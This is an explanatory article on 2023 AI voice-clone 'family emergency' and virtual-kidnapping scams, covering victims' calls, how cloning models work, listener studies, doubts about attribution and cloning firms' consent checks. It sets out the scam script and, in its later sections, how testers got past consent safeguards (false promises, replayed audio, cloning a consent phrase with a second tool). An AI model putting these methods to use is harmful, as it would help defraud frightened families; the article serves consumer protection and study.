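# AI voice-clone "family emergency" scams of 2023

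## How the scam works, and the two families in the Washington Post report

In a family emergency scam, a caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as someone acting for that relative, and asks for money at once. When the target is a grandparent, police and reporters usually call it the grandparent scam. The fraud is older than AI, but it drew fresh attention in early 2023, when families in Canada and the United States described calls in which the voice seemed to be their relative's. News reports attributed the likeness to voice cloning, in which AI uses a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them.

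*They thought loved ones were calling for help*, by the Washington Post reporter Pranshu Verma (March 2023), described a call to Ruth Card, 73, of Regina, Saskatchewan. A man who sounded just like her grandson Brandon said he was in jail, had no wallet or cellphone, and needed cash for bail. "We were convinced that we were talking to Brandon," Card told Verma. She and her husband, Greg Grace, 75, hurried to their bank and withdrew C$3,000 (about US$2,200), the daily maximum, then went to a second branch for more. The manager there took them into his office. Card recalled him saying that another customer had received a similar call and later learned that the eerily accurate voice was fake, and that the man on the phone probably wasn't Brandon.

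### The steps of the scam

The call begins with a voice in distress, and the caller needs to know little about the target. A year before Verma's article, the Regina Police Service's *grandparent scam once again targeting seniors* (2022) described callers in Card's city who said "grandpa" or "grandma" and waited. The target would answer with a grandchild's name, and the caller would use it from then on. Stuart Irvine of Mississauga, Ontario, described the same experience in CTV News' *Seniors lost $4.2M to grandparent scams this year*. When a voice said "Grampy, it's me," Irvine asked whether it was Cody, and he recalled that "that's all they needed."

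Someone else then takes over, usually within a minute. The Winnipeg Police Service's *Grandparent Scam* (2022) describes local cases in which a supposed niece, nephew or grandchild reports a car accident and an arrest, then hands the phone to a "lawyer" who can sound very professional. The handover makes the story sound official, and the imitated voice has to convince the listener only briefly. In The Star's *‘Where is my son?’* (2024), an American mother named Trapp spoke to her "son" for 30 or 45 seconds before a "police officer" came on the line, and a "public defender" called a few minutes later. Card's call, as Verma told it, had no second speaker.

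The caller then demands secrecy and speed. Callers in Canada often claim there is a "gag order", a court's ban on discussing the case, and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Emergency-grandparent scam* (2023) lists that claim alongside the demand for immediate bail. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, says scammers want secrecy because a target who talks to family or friends may realise that the story is false. Time pressure also makes the target less likely to realise this. AARP's *Grandparent Scams Take Advantage of Your Love for Your Family*, a guide from the American organisation for older people, describes the case of Gary Schildhorn. In a quick run of calls, a fake lawyer and fake court officials told him he had two hours to wire $9,000. He got a chance to think only when the calls stopped. He then rang his daughter-in-law, and the scam failed.

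The last step is a payment that the victim can't reverse. The FTC lists wire transfers, cryptocurrency, payment apps and the numbers on the back of gift cards. In Canada cash was common too. By March 2022, Winnipeg police had found couriers and rideshare drivers collecting it at victims' homes.

None of these steps needs AI, and the Canadian notices described them without it. The voice didn't have to be a good match either. In *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest*, a CBC story, Marilyn Crawford of Ontario recalled a 2021 call in which the voice sounded slightly different from her grandson's. She still agreed to pay C$9,000. Crying hides much of the difference between voices, and an illness or injury can give the caller an excuse for it. A caller in Saskatchewan told a retired psychiatric nurse that he had a high fever, according to the local station CKOM, and she grew suspicious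 because he sounded too healthy. Trapp's fake officer mentioned a broken nose. Neither report describes the caller using the ailment to explain the voice, but it would have served that purpose.

Some scammers still used unconvincing voices after cloning became cheap. Global News' *Would-be victim of grandparent scam plays along, warns others to be alert* (2025) describes a New Brunswick grandmother who recognised the fraud partly because her "grandson" had a different voice.

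### The Perkin family

Verma's second case follows the fuller script, and in this one the parents sent the money. A man claiming to be a lawyer called the parents of Benjamin Perkin, 39, and told them their son had killed a US diplomat in a car accident, was in jail and needed money for legal fees. He then put "Perkin" on the line. In Verma's account, the voice said only that he needed the money and that he loved and appreciated his parents.

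The lawyer rang back a few hours later and asked for C$21,000 (about US$15,400) before a court date that day. The parents later told their son that the call had seemed unusual, but they still felt they had really talked to him. They rushed to several banks for cash and sent it through a bitcoin terminal, a machine that exchanges banknotes for cryptocurrency. That evening the real Perkin phoned for a casual chat. The family reported the scam to Canada's federal police and did not get the money back.

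Perkin had posted YouTube videos about his snowmobiling hobby. Verma names no other possible source for a voice sample, the recording used to make a clone, but nobody established that the callers used these videos. Perkin described the voice as "close enough" for his parents to believe in it.

A story like the one the Perkins heard about a dead diplomat was already circulating in Ontario a year before the Post article. On 7 February 2022, a caller posing as a lawyer told an 80-year-old woman in the Niagara region that her grandson had rear-ended an American diplomat while using his phone. CBC News' *Fraudster stole $21K from 80-year-old Ontario woman over 4 days* reports that a "grandson" whose voice was "just like" the real one then spoke briefly on the line. She was told that she couldn't ring him because his cellphone was broken, and that she must tell nobody because the other driver was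 a diplomat. She lost a little over C$21,000. Niagara police counted 44 grandparent scams in two weeks around that time, ten of them successful. CBC described the voice as an imposter's and did not mention AI. Whether software produced the voice in the Perkins' call is therefore a separate question from whether the voice persuaded them.

### How voice cloning works

Older speech software needed hours of a person's studio recordings to imitate their voice. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google system that needed only seconds of audio, and its three parts still help explain how voice cloning works.

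Jia and colleagues trained the first part, a speaker encoder, on noisy speech from thousands of people to tell whether two recordings come from the same speaker. To do this well, the network has to reduce each recording to a fixed-length list of numbers that captures what stays the same about a voice whatever the words are. The second part turns typed text and that list into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech should have at each pitch from moment to moment. The third part, called a vocoder, turns the chart into a sound wave. Because the encoder was trained on so many speakers, it can represent a new voice from a short sample, without retraining the system for each voice.

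In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which achieves the same result by a different method. It treats speech the way a chatbot treats text. An audio compressor divides sound into 75 slices a second and describes each slice with eight codes, each chosen from 1,024 possibilities, so a three-second sample becomes 225 × 8 = 1,800 codes. The model then predicts the codes of the new speech, C, from the sounds of the typed text, x, and the codes of the sample, S. In training it learns to make the probability p(C | x, S) as high as possible. VALL-E thus continues from the sample in the same voice but with different words. Removing the sample from the first stage of prediction lowered a computed score of similarity to the speaker from 0.585 to 0.236.

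Both systems speak typed text. A different design, voice conversion, starts from a live human speaker and changes only the sound of the voice. According to Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone*, an article of August 2026, this matters for fraud because the intonation, the sobbing and the answers to unexpected questions all come from a real person. The article cites measurements in which conversion on an ordinary desktop computer added between 20 and 190 milliseconds of delay, compared with the 100 to 200 that a mobile connection already has. It argues that only conversion is usable when a victim cries and asks questions. That seems right for a long conversation but too strong for the Perkins' call, where a human mimic or a few sentences of typed speech, prepared beforehand, could have supplied the son's whole part.

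### How much audio a clone needs

"Three seconds" is the figure that most warnings repeat, and it has two sources of very different quality.

One is the VALL-E paper, in which Wang and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks and gave it three-second samples from people who were not in its training data. Six native speakers then rated how closely the result matched the real person, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 40 speakers reading audiobooks, the clones averaged 4.38 and genuine recordings of the same people 4.5. The gap was wider on a second set of recordings with more varied accents, where the clones averaged 3.81 and the genuine recordings 4.29. Some words in the cloned speech were unclear, repeated or missing. Longer samples helped, raising the computed likeness on the second set from 0.382 with three seconds to 0.484 with ten.

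This is strong evidence about short, clean samples of people reading aloud. It is weaker evidence about a sample taken from a snowmobiling video, with an engine in the background. VALL-E also copied the emotion and room echo of its sample, so a cheerful clip would tend to make a plea for bail sound cheerful. Fraudsters could not simply have obtained the system, because Microsoft did not share the code, according to *Scammers are using voice-cloning A.I. tools to sound like victims’ relatives* (Mollman, 2023) in Fortune. Card's call also came before VALL-E, since she had warned readers of her local newspaper about such scams in 2022. A follow-up paper, *VALL-E 2* (2024), reported quality on a par with human speech.

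The other source is *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a report by McAfee, which sells security software. Its researchers fed a free tool three to four seconds of a colleague's voice and got what they called an "85% match". The figure is the team's own rating of how closely the clone resembled her voice, on a scale where 85% or more counted as "high", and not the share of listeners who mistook the clone for her. The team also considered pace, breathing and natural pauses. McAfee described this method in a paragraph on the report's last page, although Notebookcheck's article states that it never published one. The method amounts to a few specialists' impression of one voice. AARP's guide now repeats the three-second figure, citing McAfee.

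McAfee's researchers found that paid tools in April 2023 already let them add emotion and inflection, so a voice cloned from a cheerful clip could be made to sound distressed. They found people with an unusual pace or rhythm harder to copy. Of the 7,054 adults in seven countries who answered McAfee's survey, 53% shared their voice online at least once a week, so samples were easy to find.

Later experiments varied the length of the voice sample, and they disagree about when a longer sample stops helping. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' ratings of likeness rose from 3.87 out of 5 with a two-second sample to 4.02 with six seconds, then barely changed. The system in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) levelled off at four seconds and did badly below two. Other systems kept improving with much longer samples. In a test with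 30 speakers, the likeness score in *RSE-TTS* (2026) rose from 0.378 at three seconds to 0.518 at twelve and 0.569 at twenty-four. A Turkish system, *Alania-2* (2026), did best with 20 to 30 seconds and very badly with a full minute. These scores come from different measuring software, so they can be compared only within each test.

Ordinary talk is harder to clone than speech read aloud. Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts*, tested spontaneous speech recorded outside the studio, comparing the longest clip available from each speaker (7.7 seconds on average) with the shortest (5.5 seconds). With the shorter clips, one system's likeness score fell from 0.35 to 0.24, and another system's share of wrong words rose from 21% to 49%. In the *Alania-2* tests, loud background noise in the sample made the model skip between 29% and 49% of the words.

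Together, the measurements suggest that a few seconds of clean audio produce a recognisable voice clone and that ten to thirty seconds produce a clearly better one. According to Notebookcheck's article, a clone for a whole phone call requires ten to sixty seconds of clean, connected speech. That estimate is a journalist's sensible reading of the research, but nobody seems to have measured it directly.

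Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, came closer than likeness scores do to measuring what a listener would believe. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial ElevenLabs service, using only each person's first two recorded responses, and asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same person, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. In a separate test, listeners who knew that some clips were artificial spotted the clones only 61% of the time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of audio per speaker and found that clones could sound as real as human recordings after both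 were carefully cleaned.

The listeners in these experiments were judging strangers' voices. A grandmother who has known the voice for decades should be harder to fool, but she is also frightened and has just been told who is supposedly calling. One small study, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), tested familiar voices by staging scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends. The calls used a clone of the familiar voice and displayed the familiar number. Recipients found the combination highly persuasive, but fourteen participants are too few to estimate a success rate, and the trusted number may have contributed to the effect.

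### What Verma reported

Verma argued that AI had made an old fraud cheaper and more convincing. The article explained that inexpensive online tools could turn a recording of a few sentences into a voice that would speak whatever a swindler typed. Its headline called the calls "an AI scam". For the two Canadian families, the article's only evidence of this was the relatives' impression of the voice and, in Card's case, a remark that a bank manager passed on from another customer. Mollman's retelling in Fortune, published the same day, stated as fact that "the cloned voice" spoke to Perkin's parents.

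The article's technical expert was Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, and later one of the three researchers behind the 2025 listening tests. "Two years ago, even a year ago, you needed a lot of audio," Farid told Verma, adding that 30 seconds from a TikTok video was now enough. Google's research system had already worked from seconds of speech in 2018, but Farid's timeline fits the tools that the public could buy and use well. His 30-second figure is also more cautious than the three seconds that soon became standard. Farid described the software as searching a vast database for similar voices, which is imprecise. The systems described above learn from thousands of speakers during training but don't search for similar voices when they produce a clone.

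Will Maxson, an assistant director in the FTC's division of marketing practices, gave jurisdiction as one reason the callers rarely face consequences. A scammer may be using a phone anywhere in the world, so it can be hard to work out which agency should take the case. He advised people to put the call on hold and ring the relative separately. He also advised them to distrust even a familiar number on the screen, since callers can fake the number that appears, which is known as caller ID spoofing.

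Eva Velasquez, chief executive of the Identity Theft Resource Center, had spent 21 years investigating consumer fraud at the San Diego District Attorney's Office. She said many police departments can't afford a fraud unit. Larger departments assign their staff to cases they can solve, and a victim who can report only a voice and a vanished payment gives them little to go on, particularly when the loss is small. "Where do they start?" Velasquez asked. Card had lost no money, so she did not report her call to the police.

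## Jennifer DeStefano's call, and whether the voices were cloned

Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, lost no money either, but she went to the police and later to the US Senate. Her call was a virtual kidnapping, in which a caller demands ransom for someone who has not been kidnapped. The caller targeted a parent and threatened violence, whereas Card's caller had targeted a grandparent and asked for bail money.

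### The call of 20 January 2023

DeStefano gave the fullest account of the call in her written statement to the Senate, *Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On a Friday afternoon, her husband was in northern Arizona with their daughter Briana, 15, who was training for ski races. DeStefano was arriving at a dance studio to meet a younger daughter, Aubrey, when she got a call from an unknown number. She nearly ignored it, but answered because ski racing is dangerous and doctors and hospitals often call from unknown numbers.

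A sobbing girl said "mom", and then said she had messed up. DeStefano assumed the girl had fallen and asked what had happened. A man's voice told the girl to lie down and put her head back, and the girl cried that bad men had her and begged for help. The man then said that if DeStefano told anyone or called the police, he would drug and assault her daughter and leave her in Mexico.

DeStefano muted him, ran into the studio and screamed for help. One mother called 911 while another helped Aubrey phone the family. The man demanded $1 million, and when DeStefano said that was impossible, he lowered it to $50,000. She asked for bank details, but he refused a transfer because the police could trace it. He said she would have to get into a white van with a bag over her head, carrying the cash, or both she and her daughter would die. She kept negotiating, hoping the police would arrive first.

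Meanwhile, the second mother reached DeStefano's husband, who found Briana resting in bed. DeStefano did not believe the news until she had spoken to Briana herself and repeatedly asked whether it was really her. Then she told the men she would stop them, and hung up.

When she called the police to pursue the matter, they told her it was a prank call and that such calls happened often. She said they saw no crime because nobody had been kidnapped and no money had been transferred. They offered to have an officer call her from another unknown number.

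DeStefano told this story to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law on 13 June 2023. She asked Congress to act before AI used in this way, "uncontrolled, unguarded and without consequence", destroyed people's trust in familiar voices, but she didn't back a particular bill. Her sharpest complaint was about punishment, and she wondered whether she would have had to get into the van before anyone could prosecute.

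### Gary Schildhorn's call

Five months later a second Senate committee, the Special Committee on Aging, heard from Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer with more than 40 years' experience. Schildhorn (2023), in *Modern Scams*, described a call from February 2020 in the voice of his son, Brett. The voice, crying, said that he had hit a pregnant woman's car, that the police had arrested him, and that he might have a broken nose. It gave the name and number of a public defender, "Barry Goldstein". When Schildhorn promised to call Goldstein and then ring his son straight back, the voice replied, "You can't, they took my phone."

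An accomplice who answered the phone as the county courthouse confirmed the case number and said the judge had cut bail from $150,000 to $90,000, so Schildhorn had to pay a tenth of that, $9,000. Goldstein directed him to kiosks that turned out to be bitcoin terminals. After Brett appeared on a video call from work, Schildhorn kept Goldstein talking. He said he couldn't find Goldstein's name in Martindale-Hubbell, a directory of American lawyers, and Goldstein promptly sent a fake listing.

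The Philadelphia police would not take the case because Schildhorn had lost nothing. The FBI told him it knew of the scam, but the callers used untraceable phones and nobody could recover a bitcoin payment. Schildhorn said he had no doubt that he had heard his son's voice, down to its exact cadence. He called AI "the only conclusion I can come up with".

### What anyone checked

Attribution means establishing that AI, not a human actor, made the voice in a particular call. A case from January 2024 had the kind of evidence this requires, because there was a recording to examine and the people responsible were known. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded message in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues name the consultant behind the message, the man he paid $150 to make the audio, and the tool that man used, ElevenLabs.

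No recording has surfaced of the voices that Card, the Perkins, DeStefano or Schildhorn heard, and no account of their calls mentions a forensic analysis. *‘Mom, these bad men have me’*, Karimi's CNN report of April 2023, stated that law enforcement had not verified the use of AI in DeStefano's case. The Scottsdale police had audio of the other mother's 911 call. In the part that Karimi quoted, the dispatcher immediately called it "a very popular scam" and asked whether the scammer wanted gift cards. DeStefano testified that this mother came back from the phone and told her that 911 knew of an AI scam that could copy a loved one's voice. DeStefano therefore heard about AI second-hand during the call, as part of a description of a type of fraud, and nobody had examined the voice at that point.

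News outlets soon stopped treating the cloning as uncertain. Popular Science's *A mom thought her daughter had been kidnapped* added in its headline that "it was just AI mimicking her voice", and CBS News told viewers that DeStefano had learned the call was "a popular AI scam". In April 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added the call to its database of AI incidents. The OECD's entry, *AI Voice Cloning Used in Kidnapping Scam Against Arizona Mother* (2023), counts the call as an incident because the use of AI is "explicitly mentioned". Both the entry's summary and this reasoning are labelled "AI generated". The entry adds no evidence of cloning beyond the news stories it draws on. ABC News was more careful. In Green and Weintraub's *Experts warn of rise in scammers using AI to mimic voices* (2023), a video caption refers to an "alleged AI voice scam".

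Without recordings, the remaining test is whether the callers could have made a clone, which depends on what voice samples they could get and what tools were on sale.

| Call | Possible voice sample | Cloning tools at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Schildhorn, February 2020 | None named | Expensive one-off projects and published research |
| Card, 2022 or earlier | None named | Commercial services, but ElevenLabs not yet open to the public |
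| DeStefano, January 2023 | Ski-race videos on Briana's public Instagram account | Cheap services only just arriving |
| Perkin, reported March 2023 | YouTube videos about snowmobiling | Cheap services on sale by the time of the report |

Schildhorn's call, in February 2020, is the hardest to reconcile with a clone because it came so early. In 2019 the Toronto company Dessa copied the voice of the podcaster Joe Rogan, but the New Yorker's *The Terrifying A.I. Scam That Uses Your Loved One’s Voice* (2024) reports that this took a lot of money and hundreds of hours of recordings. Google's researchers had already published a method that needed only seconds of audio, so a skilled programmer could have built a voice-cloning tool by the time of the call. But the "son" also answered Schildhorn's promise to call back. A scammer using speech generated from typed text would have had to guess her remark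 beforehand or type very fast, while a human actor could simply have replied.

By May 2021 a start-up called Respeecher was selling a better method, voice conversion, which kept the speaker's emotion and inflection (Fortune, 2021). ElevenLabs later made cloning available to anyone with a credit card for $5 a month. The New Yorker article dates its service to 2022, just early enough for a clone to have been possible in DeStefano's case.

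The sobs DeStefano heard are a separate reason to doubt that the voice was cloned. Hany Farid told Karimi that, as far as he knew, the software of the time could not give a cloned voice a wide range of emotions, such as those of a terrified child, though he would not rule it out. His doubt applies best to programs that read typed text aloud. Voice conversion like Respeecher's would have carried over the sobs of whoever was acting the part.

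### The case for a human voice

The rival explanation is that a person cried into the phone and the listener mistook the voice for a family member's. Karimi notes that fake kidnappers had already used generic recordings of people screaming, and an FBI spokesperson, Siobhan Johnson, said that a distraught parent often won't question whether the voice is real. Johnson also said the FBI had seen no rise in virtual kidnappings since the new AI tools appeared.

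Telephones carry only a narrow band of frequencies, which removes some of the differences between voices and helps an impostor. A moderator of a Reddit forum about scams made this argument to an Illinois mother who believed that fraudsters had cloned her daughter's voice, according to Frank on Fraud's *No One Believes She Was Victim Of An AI Clone Scam*. The moderator added that emotion makes people misidentify voices and that no post on the forum had contained evidence of a machine-made voice. However, Jonathan Anderson, a computer security expert at Memorial University in Canada, told AARP's podcast *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams* that the missing frequencies would also help a cloned voice pass as real.

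The listener also supplies much of the voice's identity. A sobbing girl who says "mom" will sound like a daughter to anyone who has one, and DeStefano already feared that hers had been hurt. In the words she quoted to the Senate, neither the girl nor the man used Briana's name. The girl's lines also don't depend on what DeStefano said, so a recording with pauses would have fitted the exchange. In the 911 audio, the other mother says the man won't let DeStefano talk to her daughter, and DeStefano can be heard shouting that she wants to.

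Then there are the calls that nobody hears about. A person who gets an unconvincing voice hangs up and has no story for a reporter. Farid told the New Yorker that a scammer could fail 99% of the time and still get very rich. Among people who recognised the voice, the odds that they heard a clone and not an actor are

(clone calls × share that convince) : (actor calls × share that convince).

If actors made 1,000 calls and convinced 2% of listeners, while scammers using cloned voices made ten calls and convinced 80%, the actors would leave twenty families certain they had heard a relative and the cloners would leave eight. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show why sincere and certain witnesses can't establish that a voice was cloned. If actors were far more common than cloners in early 2023, they could have made most of the calls that families found convincing.

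Some details fit this explanation less well. DeStefano told Karimi that Briana is not a screamer and tries to contain her feelings, and that the crying matched. A stock recording would be unlikely to match in that way. But Karimi's own account describes the girl's voice as yelling and screaming, while the New Yorker article describes controlled sobs, so it is hard to know how close the match was. Aubrey also thought the voice was her sister's, but she heard it after her mother had run in shouting for help.

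Other callers knew things about the family. RaeLee Jorgensen, a teacher's aide, told the New Yorker of a call from her son's number in which his voice used his family nickname. A late-night call to a Brooklyn couple displayed the husband's mother's number. They heard what seemed to be both of his parents, and one voice used the mother's first name and asked for the husband by his. The husband worked in law enforcement, and a colleague listened in and took notes, but the article mentions no recording. The names and numbers show that someone had researched these families or had access to their data. That person could also have found a voice sample, but the knowledge alone would have made a human actor far more believable.

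DeStefano told the Senate that some of her neighbours had described calls in which they heard the voices of young children. These children had no phones and did not appear on social media. She presented the accounts as a sign of how far the threat had spread, but if no recording of a child was available, an actor is a simpler explanation than a cloned voice.

The Reddit commenters went too far in calling live cloning "not technically feasible". Another commenter pointed out that a fraudster could type replies and play them with a short delay. Voice conversion also now works during a call. The Reddit commenters' other point, that the scam doesn't need AI, is much stronger, and court cases support it.

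### The scam rings in court

In February 2025 a federal grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam that took more than $21 million from older Americans, according to VTDigger's *More than 2 dozen Canadians charged in Vermont in grandparent scam* (2025). The callers worked from call centres in and around Montreal between the summer of 2021 and June 2024. They allegedly claimed to be relatives, usually grandchildren, who had been arrested after a car crash and needed bail, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *25 Canadians charged in multimillion-dollar American 'grandparent scam'*. Prosecutors announced charges against seven more people in May 2026, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026). The victims lived in Vermont and more than 40 other states.

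These accounts of the charges describe people lying over the telephone and do not mention cloned voices. The same is true of an earlier case in Kentucky, in which callers in Canadian call centres convinced older people that a grandchild had an emergency. IRS's *Canadian man is the sixth and final defendant sentenced* (2025) reports a prison term of five years and one month for the last of six defendants to be sentenced.

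Prosecutors can prove fraud without showing how a voice was made, so their silence about AI doesn't rule it out. The alleged Vermont scheme also began before cheap voice-cloning tools existed, but it continued for well over a year after they arrived, with people posing as grandchildren. Its size suggests that human callers can fool a great many grandparents. The Vermont charges are still unproven, and at least one defendant, whom Nicaragua handed over in March 2026, has pleaded not guilty.

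### What listeners can and can't recognise

Laboratory tests give the best support for the families' belief that a clone could have fooled them. In the Berkeley experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners usually took a clone for the real speaker. The researchers had not told them that any of the voices were artificial, and someone answering the phone has no such warning either. The clones were still somewhat less convincing than real recordings, since the typical listener said "same" every time when both clips were genuine and came from one speaker.

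The 300 people who had to pick out the clones did only slightly better with the real voices, recognising 67% of them, where guessing would give 50%. One listener in five did no better than chance on the clones. The clips averaged about five seconds, and longer ones were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. DeStefano twice asked what had happened and got no real answer.

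The London researchers found that listeners were even less able to tell real voices from clones. Lavan and colleagues played 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 people to 50 British listeners, who called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. A standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real voices called human, F is the share of clones called human, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A listener who can't tell the two apart scores zero. The listeners averaged 0.10, too close to zero to count as a difference, and another 50 people averaged 0.13 in a repeat of the experiment.

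In the same experiments, Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 81% of the real recordings to be human when they were mixed with less convincing AI voices, but only 62% when the same recordings were mixed with good clones. People who expect fakes start to doubt real voices, so a victim's later judgement that a voice "must have been AI" is no more reliable than the first judgement that it was a daughter. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them.

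None of these clips came over a phone line, and Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from theirs, so they contained nothing like a sob. The listeners also didn't know the speakers, and a relative might be better at spotting a clone. Anderson thought a clone of his voice sounded a lot like him, but his wife thought it sounded like a computer imitating him. But Barrington and colleagues expect people who aren't concentrating on the voice to be easier to fool.

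One of the Berkeley results also counts against the human-actor explanation. Listeners rarely confused two different people, even though software had picked the most similar voice available. An ordinary actor should fool even fewer listeners in a quiet test. The most important unknown here is how much better the actor would do while crying over the phone to a frightened parent, and nobody seems to have measured that. Measuring it would require an experiment in which relatives heard both a sobbing clone and a sobbing stranger.

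### Deborah Del Mastro's call in 2026

By 2026 the old objection about tools no longer applied. In May of that year, a man called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, from an unknown number and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. According to Arshad (2026) in the Fortune article *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter in a panic attack, saying that she loved her and was scared, before the voice was "just cut off". The man ordered Del Mastro to get dressed, leave the house and not speak to anyone.

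She obeyed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He then sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When she couldn't find her daughter there, she finally called her and learned that the daughter had been at work all day.

A clone is much more plausible here than in Schildhorn's case. Cheap services could produce one from a short clip, and a prepared recording can deliver a brief plea that ends before the mother can reply. An actor or a stock recording could also deliver it. Fortune's headline states the cloning as fact, but the article's evidence is that Del Mastro recognized the voice, the same kind of evidence DeStefano had three years earlier. Arshad doesn't identify a voice sample or mention any recording or analysis of the call. The Martinez police are still investigating. The caller's devices, or a customer record at a cloning company,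 could show whether anyone copied the daughter's voice.

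## What the voice-cloning companies did

A company's records can identify who ordered a cloned voice only if the company collected the customer's details. In early 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs let people clone voices on free accounts. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) reported that a few minutes of audio were enough. Verma reported prices from zero to $330 a month. Fortune dated the public test version to January 2023, later than the New Yorker did. Fortune's date leaves little or no time between the release and DeStefano's call on January 20.

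Pranksters were the first to misuse ElevenLabs' voice-cloning tool, circulating fake clips of Bill Gates saying that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS and of the actress Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reported that by 1 February the company had promised to stop free users from creating custom voices, ban abusive accounts and release a tool for detecting AI audio. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reported that the company also considered making users read a sample prompt aloud instead of uploading a recording.

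### Payment details and tracing

Charging for voice cloning adds little cost for a criminal who hopes to collect thousands of dollars. The main benefit of charging is that a payment card may identify the customer. But the card may be stolen, or the customer may be in another country. Investigators also need a reason to ask a particular company about a voice, which usually requires a recording.

Siwei Lyu, a deepfake specialist at the University at Buffalo, ran a copy of the January 2024 Biden robocall through ElevenLabs' own detector and concluded that the company's software had probably made it. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) adds that the detector gave an 84% match for a version that the security company Pindrop had cleaned up. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible.

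No public report appears to have traced any of the 2023 family calls to a named product. A later conviction did not provide such evidence either. In an April 2026 letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress put online, Senator Maggie Hassan described a New York man sentenced to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. One victim recalled "my son's voice full of terror". Hassan cited the victims' belief that AI made the voices, but she named no cloning tool in the case.

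### What Consumer Reports tested

The simplest safeguard is a tick-box where customers declare that they have the right to clone a voice. The company doesn't check whether this is true. The declaration gives it grounds to close an account later, but doesn't stop anyone willing to lie.

A consent check requires the speaker to provide evidence of consent, usually a recording of a set sentence. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which examined how six companies handled consent. The organisation's researchers acted as ordinary customers and tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent the companies questions.

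| Product | What it required | How researchers could get past it | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box or similar promise | Make the promise | $5 |
| Speechify | Tick-box or similar promise | Make the promise | Free |
| PlayHT | Tick-box or similar promise | Make the promise | Free |
| Lovo | Tick-box or similar promise | Make the promise | Free |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | Play a recording into the microphone | $1 |
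| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Clone the statement with another service | Free |

News reports differed on how many products had failed. NBC News, in a story carried by NBC Miami, counted five with easily bypassed safeguards because it included Resemble AI. But IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that the researchers' clone from that service was not "compelling". Resemble AI's requirement for live audio therefore gave some protection, if only by lowering the quality of the sample.

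The test was small, covering six products and one employee's voice, but a single successful clone is enough to show that a product had no working consent check. The test didn't measure how often criminals used these services. Four of the companies, including Descript, asked new customers only for a name and an email address, as Thomas Claburn reported in The Register, so a fraudster could have used their products almost anonymously. The assessment also found that PlayHT and Speechify suggested pranks as a use for their voices.

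Several of the companies had defended their practices when Consumer Reports wrote to them in November 2024. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation, while the other five did not immediately answer Claburn. ElevenLabs had considered making users read a prompt two years earlier, but a customer could still clone a stranger's voice for $5 by promising that they had permission.

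### Consent checks since then

Speechify did badly again in July 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked regulators to investigate the company. The testers found that Speechify now displayed a script for the speaker to read but accepted a recording of any words. Users could also skip the script just by uploading a file and ticking a box.

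The testers next typed in scripts from known scams, and Speechify's voices read them all aloud. In one, a tearful grandchild asks for $5,000 bail after a car accident and says not to tell Mom and Dad. The advocacy group's legal conclusions about the company are only allegations, but the tests were simple, and anyone with an account could have repeated them.

Two months later Speechify changed the rules for software developers who build its cloning into their own products. Until then, developers only had to send the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that since 23 September 2026 the developer has had to request a phrase, which expires quickly and works only once, and record the speaker reading it. Speechify transcribes the recording to check the words, compares the voice with the sample, and rejects the request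 if either fails to match. Voices cloned under the old rules still work. The notice does not mention the Studio website that the Federation tested.

Requiring a new phrase each time protects much better than a fixed script, because a fraudster can't find an old recording of the target saying it. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a similar design in which a language model writes two new sentences for every request, one giving consent and one adding a variety of sounds. The remaining weakness, which Consumer Reports identified at Descript, is that a fraudster can use a second cloning tool without a consent check to read the phrase in the target's voice.

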